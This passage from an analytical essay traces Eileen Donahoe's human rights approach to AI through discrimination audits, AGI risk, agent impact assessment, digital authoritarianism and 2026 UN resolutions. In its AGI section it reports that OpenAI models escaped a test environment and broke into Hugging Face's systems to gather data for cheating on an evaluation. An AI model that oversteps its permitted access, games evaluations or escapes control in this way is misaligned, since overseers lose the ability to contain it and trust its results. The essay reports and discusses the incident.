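To check for discrimination, the agency must know which claimants belong to the minority, but collecting that information intrudes on their privacy. Jones recommends settling such conflicts through the legal tests of necessity and proportionality. Donahoe described these tests, along with legality, in Stanford HAI's *Governments Aren’t Yet Serious About AI’s Risk to Human Rights* (2020). She asked whether a measure is necessary to deal with a genuine danger, whether the intrusion is proportionate to the benefit, whether a less intrusive alternative exists and whether the government's aim is legitimate. Under these tests,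 the agency could probably justify a confidential audit of a sample of claims, but not a permanent ethnic register open to every caseworker.

The same tests can apply to the system itself. If officials could easily recheck every rejection, running the system without that check would be hard to defend. In the undated essay, Donahoe wrote that digitisation had "necessitated" machine decisions, because people cannot process so much data. Under her own test, the first question may be whether the agency needs to collect it all.

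None of this establishes what error rate is tolerable. Suppose the caseworkers whom the system replaced had wrongly rejected 8% of each group, 160 minority claimants and 640 others. The system would then have cut wrongful rejections from 800 to 500 but almost doubled the number among minority claimants. Non-discrimination law gives a strong reason to fix the gap between the groups' error rates before using the system. It does not determine how small the gap must become, or whether to return to the caseworkers and their 800 errors in the meantime.

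The size of the gap also depends on how the agency measures it. The percentages above are shares of all claimants, including people who did not qualify. If 1,500 of the minority claimants and 1,000 of the others were entitled to the benefit, the system wrongly refused 20% of the entitled people in each group. A court might still find discrimination, but the Declaration does not specify which comparison to use.

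### Artificial general intelligence

Donahoe and Metzger set aside the fear that machines might come to control society, saying that it concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning, which did not yet exist and "may never exist". This was a common view, and three years later Su still placed AGI "very much in the far future". But Risse (2019), in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, still discussed the possibility that people would have to live with machines intellectually superior to them, while calling it highly speculative.

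The dismissal looks worse in hindsight. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) describes how, by late 2026, AI could match or exceed expert reasoning in a growing number of fields, and how in September leaders of the top AI companies publicly warned of loss of control and even human extinction. Earlier that year, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to collect data for cheating on an evaluation. Whether or not these models count as AGI, they had acted outside their developer's control.

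The omission does less damage to the framework itself. Donahoe and Metzger had already applied article 3 to weapons beyond human control, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the right to life as a basis for an international duty on states to regulate AI. It argues that this right binds all states through customary law, whichever treaties they have ratified. It also notes that AI may help protect life, for example in disease outbreaks, so the duty does not simply favour stopping development. The duty also does not specify how much testing is enough. Compensation is no use after a catastrophe, so protection would depend almost entirely on prevention, for which human rights law offers procedures but few technical standards.

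Domino and Weedon worry about the opposite mistake, arguing that talk of future catastrophe treats risk as a property of the AI model and draws attention away from the people AI is harming now. After the Hugging Face break-in, much of the coverage was about a "rogue" agent. An independent investigation did not cover governance, although it described several human design decisions that had contributed. Someone taking a human rights approach would ask who made those decisions and what those people owe to anyone affected. Engineers trying to prevent the next escape also need to know who made the decisions, so concerns about future catastrophe and present harm compete for attention more than they conflict.

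### Impact assessment in 2026

AI agents, which carry out tasks and use other software on their own, have made impact assessment harder. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) reported on a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, an organisation for technology and human rights to which Donahoe belongs. Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law explained there that an agent may share data between services or pass work to other agents. A person may have agreed only to the first step, and may be unable to trace any resulting harm or seek a remedy.

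Agents also change after release as they store memories and gain access to new tools. Wisniak's organisation therefore concludes that due diligence must continue throughout a system's life. The vendor in the invented case could have assessed its system properly and still missed a problem that began a year later, when the agency connected the system to police records.

Wisniak recommends assessing each use separately, starting with those that pose the most severe risks, such as policing and immigration enforcement, where the people affected are least able to object. Other researchers are trying to assess the underlying models. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) proposes a three-stage method, and *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) pilots a standard test. Such tests are quicker to repeat when a model changes, but they cannot show how a benefits office will use the model's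 answers. A company could also present a good score as proof that it respects human rights, which Su calls mistaking metrics for compliance.

A single score can mislead, even as a measure of the model. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 1,152 scenarios in which an action would limit a right in the Declaration. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than on civil and political ones. They also endorsed limits more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and the results changed with the wording of the prompt and with whether the models chose a rating or answered freely.

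## Rivalry with authoritarian states, government service and AI standards, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Donahoe began to present the dispute over human rights online as a contest between two systems of government. In *System Rivalry*, published by Just Security, she wrote about digital authoritarianism, in which a state uses digital technology to watch, censor and control its population, and about the export of that model to other countries. She thought democracies were responding to one abusive technology at a time and had no attractive model of their own to offer.

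### Digital authoritarianism as a rival model

Campaigners for internet freedom once assumed that no government could control an open network. Donahoe thought AI had proved them wrong, because it can produce propaganda in bulk and check far more messages for forbidden content than human censors can. In an interview published as *Reversing the tide on tech & democracy* (Hendrix, 2021), she told Yaël Eisenstat, a former Facebook executive and CIA officer, that the whole movement had been "incredibly naive".

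Her main example was China, which kept the population of Xinjiang under close surveillance and sold similar systems abroad through its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. These sales gave it lasting influence over fragile states and new sources of data. China also promoted its own technical protocols at the International Telecommunication Union, which worried Donahoe because a protocol that makes surveillance easy can spread with every device that uses it.

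Donahoe wrote that China had persuaded most delegations at the Human Rights Council to support its use of technology in Hong Kong and Xinjiang. That support was awkward for her wider argument, which relied on the Council's 2012 consensus, because it suggested that governments could accept the general rule and then support a state accused of breaking it.

A year earlier, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* (2020) had argued instead that authoritarian governments turn to these technologies mainly because they are insecure. Free communication threatens them, so they have to control it, but controlling it creates new risks for their rule. Both accounts can be true, since a government that censors out of fear can still sell its tools. But if fear is the motive, a better democratic model will not change how these governments behave. It could only influence countries still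 choosing between suppliers.

Donahoe wanted democracies to change their own conduct first. Their police and intelligence agencies had gradually come to use personal data with few limits, and she thought their practices did not differ enough from those of authoritarian states. She proposed that governments carry out human rights impact assessments before they buy, use or regulate AI, applying the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality in each one, and that they require companies to do the same. These assessments are voluntary for companies under the UN Guiding Principles, but her proposal would make them mandatory under national law.

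She also wanted democracies to return to the bodies that set technical standards and diplomatic norms. "We do not need new principles," she wrote, but democracies still disagreed about what the existing ones required. She proposed a global process, open to companies and civil society, to settle their disputes over surveillance, platform regulation and AI.

Finally, Donahoe called for investment in AI and quantum computing, and for exports of digital infrastructure to developing countries. She reasoned that countries that lead in technology gain influence over norms. That may be right, but a leading country must also want to use that influence to support human rights, which she took for granted in the essay.

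### Two kinds of sovereignty

In the interview, Donahoe said that governments had long claimed repression inside their borders was nobody else's business, and that with cyber sovereignty China was now making the same claim about the internet. She did not think every national internet law fit this description. She considered the "digital sovereignty" that European governments spoke of a different idea, and she hoped someone would develop a version of it for citizens, with technology that gave them control.

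The distinction can be hard to apply. Two governments might pass identically worded laws requiring hospitals to store patient records inside the country, one to keep them from foreign spies and the other so that its own police can read them. On Donahoe's account, the test is whether a government accepts that outsiders may judge its law by human rights standards. But a government can accept this in principle and ignore the judgement, so the test identifies open opponents of human rights law better than it identifies abusers.

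Eisenstat then raised a problem with American leadership. She said American technology companies had helped bring about major human rights violations, and gave Facebook in Myanmar as the main example. Donahoe replied that there "really isn't a tension", because governments already had a duty to regulate companies that harm people at home or abroad, and companies had their own responsibilities under the Guiding Principles.

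Donahoe explained in her reply who ought to act, but someone in Myanmar could not use that answer to force them to act. New regulation would have to come from Congress, and she said she was not hopeful because its members were so divided over basic values such as free expression. Her view of duties abroad also went further than the US government's reading of the covenant on civil and political rights.

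### Universal rights and a bloc of democracies

Donahoe's best argument for the human rights framework was that nearly every government had accepted it. But if a group of democracies promotes the framework as part of a rivalry with China, other governments can dismiss it as their foreign policy. For example, a government that bought Chinese equipment because it was cheap may take criticism of its surveillance as a demand to change sides.

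Donahoe answered that the human rights framework did not belong to the democracies, because states had negotiated it internationally and it already had the status of international law. Anyone who appealed to it was asking other governments to keep a promise they had made. Democracies had to keep it too, and she pointed out that the EU's highest court had struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, because American agencies might access Europeans' data. The framework allowed Europe and the United States to weigh privacy against free expression differently, provided that their rules were compatible and protected the same basic rights.

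This is a good answer to the charge that the rights are partisan. It is weaker on how to interpret them, which Donahoe said was the remaining work. Her proposed process was global, but its purpose was to resolve disagreements "among democratic actors". Other governments would receive an interpretation they had not helped to write, the same complaint she and Metzger had made about private ethics codes in 2019. But if every government took part, those that censor would help decide what free expression means.

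### Special Envoy for Digital Freedom

Donahoe returned to government as the State Department's Special Envoy for Digital Freedom, serving from September 2023 to December 2024. The post let her pursue the kind of diplomacy she had recommended. But many officials shape a government's position, so the department's results in this period are not evidence of what she achieved personally.

The most widely supported of these results was a UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The United States led the negotiations, more than 120 other states backed the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2024, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly called for respect for human rights in the design, development, deployment and use of AI. The resolution applied the Council's 2012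 position to AI and, like the earlier text, created no legal duty. In July 2024 the State Department published a voluntary guide to managing AI's risks to human rights.

In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the treaty would not bind the country without ratification.

Donahoe took up her post in the last months of the United States' 2023 term as chair of the Freedom Online Coalition. The Coalition's members coordinate their diplomacy and issue joint statements, but they cannot compel one another to act.

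Donahoe is now managing partner of Sympatico Ventures, which invests in AI assurance (products and services that test AI systems and check whether they meet a standard). This is relevant to her recent work because rules that require more testing and auditing would probably increase demand for such products. It is not a reason to reject her proposals, and she had been recommending impact assessments for years.

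### The 2026 argument about AI standards

In February 2026, as governments met in India for a summit on AI, Donahoe and Konstantinos Komaitis, formerly of the Internet Society, published the essay *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards*. They argued that control over AI depends less on territory than on the technical standards that connect its parts. They wrote mainly for "middle powers", countries with capable public services but too little money or market power to compete in building the most advanced models.

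They start from vendor lock-in. A health ministry may buy a model, monitoring tools and the software that connects the model to patient records, all from one company. If these work only with each other, the ministry cannot replace the model without rebuilding everything else, so it must accept the company's prices and its assumptions about acceptable risk. With open standards, the ministry could change one part and keep the others. The problem grows with AI agents, because whoever controls the connections between agents, tools and databases also controls what the agents can do.

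Donahoe and Komaitis made six recommendations to governments:

1. Treat AI standards as a strategic matter, and coordinate the work of different ministries in the bodies that write them.
2. Use public contracts to require open interfaces, modular design and systems that can move between suppliers.
3. Concentrate regulation on what a government can control now, such as logging, evaluation, human oversight and the way models use other tools.
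4. Prepare domestic data in secure, standard formats that work with any model.
5. Form blocs with similar countries, so that their combined market is too large for AI companies to ignore.
6. Pay for open-source software that connects AI models and coordinates their work.

They based much of their confidence on the internet, which they said had thrived because its core protocols were open. But email and the web also use open protocols, and a few companies still came to dominate search and social networks. Donahoe had described the results herself in 2016. Open standards make it easier to leave a supplier, but they do not ensure a good alternative exists.

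This worry became practical later in 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the US government held back the release of Fable 5, an advanced American model, and that many US partners wanted assurances that they would keep their access to such models. Participants at a July Brookings meeting said several firms were turning to Chinese models or combining them with American ones. Firms that can switch in this way are better off, as Donahoe and Komaitis would predict. But the participants also thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents, which would force other countries to choose between them or pay to support both.

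The essay does not mention human rights. In 2021 Donahoe wanted standards to keep repression out of technology, and she hoped for the digital sovereignty of citizens. In the essay, sovereignty belongs to governments, and standards preserve their ability to choose. An essay for officials at a summit need not repeat her whole philosophy, and some of its proposals would help protect rights. The benefits agency in the earlier example could use logs to trace a wrongful rejection, and could more easily replace the vendor responsible. But it could also move the same discriminatory rules to a cheaper supplier, and a repressive government could use the same logs to track its critics. To prevent that, officials would have to add the tests of necessity and proportionality that Donahoe set out elsewhere.

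### The United States changes course

By then the US government had abandoned much of the diplomacy Donahoe had worked on. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the US to stop participating in the Human Rights Council, where its latest term had just expired. The same order, number 14199, began a review of US support for all international organisations. On 7 January 2026 Trump followed the order with a memorandum withdrawing the US from 66 organisations, 31 in the UN system and 35 outside it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *U.S. withdraws from international organizations considered contrary to national interests* (2026).

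The Federal Register (2026) lists the Freedom Online Coalition among the organisations the United States is leaving. The Coalition received formal notice on 10 February, a week before Donahoe's essay with Komaitis appeared, and said that it regretted the decision and remained open to the country's return. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the organisations "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty", according to TechRadar's *US withdraws from internet freedom bodies it deems "wasteful, ineffective and harmful"*. *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom* (Komaitis, 2026) described the Coalition as the only alliance explicitly committed to defending human rights and openness online.

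Rubio's argument differs from cyber sovereignty because leaving a voluntary coalition does not involve claiming control of the internet. But the United States had also stopped cooperating with the Universal Periodic Review, in which the Council examines every UN member's human rights record in turn. In the International Service for Human Rights' *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups named the United States alongside Nicaragua for persistent non-cooperation. Refusing outside review is much closer to the position Donahoe had criticised in China.

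Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets AI developers give the US government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. According to Brookings, the arrangement is voluntary and the order rules out compulsory licensing. A security memorandum issued three days later, which replaced one from the Biden administration, directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Donahoe had asked democracies to restrain their own use of AI and expected companies to help prevent abuses, but under the memorandum a company that refuses a use on human rights grounds could lose its contract.

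The United States still led an alliance, but its subject was now the supply of chips and rare earths. The State Department launched the Pax Silica initiative in December 2025 to secure these supplies, and it had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. That month, 34 countries also joined the United States in a statement favouring AI-led growth. Donahoe had predicted that fear of China would bring the allies together, and to some extent it did. She had also expected American leadership in technology to bring leadership on human rights, but it did not.

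China presented itself as a partner for countries that wanted to build their own AI capacity. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the Brookings meeting noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and some thought the organisation was mostly for show.

### The first UN Dialogue on AI

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created the forum by consensus to let all governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026) records that one thematic session was on human rights. The Freedom Online Coalition, which now has 41 member countries, not including the United States, asked for AI governance to be based on human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom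 Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

Governments disagreed on this. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares their opening positions. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to international human rights law. Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights, and neither did the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries.

These differences match the divide between democracies and authoritarian states only loosely. Japan is a democracy and a member of the Freedom Online Coalition, and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. A short speech that omits human rights is also weak evidence that a government rejects them. The scholars found that access to AI technology was the most common theme. According to Brookings, in consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first.

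The Dialogue did not commit states to anything substantive. Its main product was a summary by the co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the protection of human rights and children was one of several recurring themes in the summary. The co-chairs said that bringing human rights into AI governance would take practical work as well as declarations, and Donahoe shares this view. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any later sessions.

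### Resolution 63/15

The UN's human rights office had already done some of the practical work in a study published on 18 June 2026. The study set out what existing law requires of states at each stage of an AI system's life, with due diligence as the central duty, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. On 7 September Volker Türk, who heads the office, asked governments to go further by agreeing on "red lines" for AI and setting up independent checks on its safety, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported. Existing human rights principles could justify such limits, but governments would still have to negotiate them.

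On 6 October the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights without a vote. It had passed resolutions on digital technology every two years since 2019, but this was its first detailed text on AI alone, as Yuval Shany explains in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*.

Bangladesh led the resolution with a core group of Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal, according to the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24.com (2026). This is the best recent evidence for Donahoe's claim that the framework does not belong to Western democracies. Several of these governments would not belong to any alliance of democracies, and the United States did not help lead the group. However, the resolution had only 13 co-sponsors, far fewer public supporters than the 85 Donahoe counted for the 2012 resolution.

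The Council reaffirms in the resolution's operative paragraphs that international law applies to the design, development, use and governance of AI. It calls on states to consider human rights when they write AI rules, and to take "appropriate measures" against harm. Governments may take account of their national circumstances and capacities, which leaves them to decide much of what is appropriate. The preamble, which explains the Council's reasons, contains more specific ideas, including impact assessments, meaningful human oversight and access to remedies. None of this is legally binding. Shany welcomed the resolution but thought it fell short in several ways.

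The sponsors gave a lot of attention to inequality between countries. Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, an article for the International Commission of Jurists, highlighted the Council's insistence that a few actors should not hold all the technical capacity. The groups writing for ISHR welcomed the Council's attention to economic and social rights and to AI's effects on the environment, but regretted that it had not dealt adequately with AI-enabled surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association. Donahoe had listed surveillance first among the forms of repression she described in 2021, and in Geneva she had helped to create a special rapporteur for freedom of assembly.
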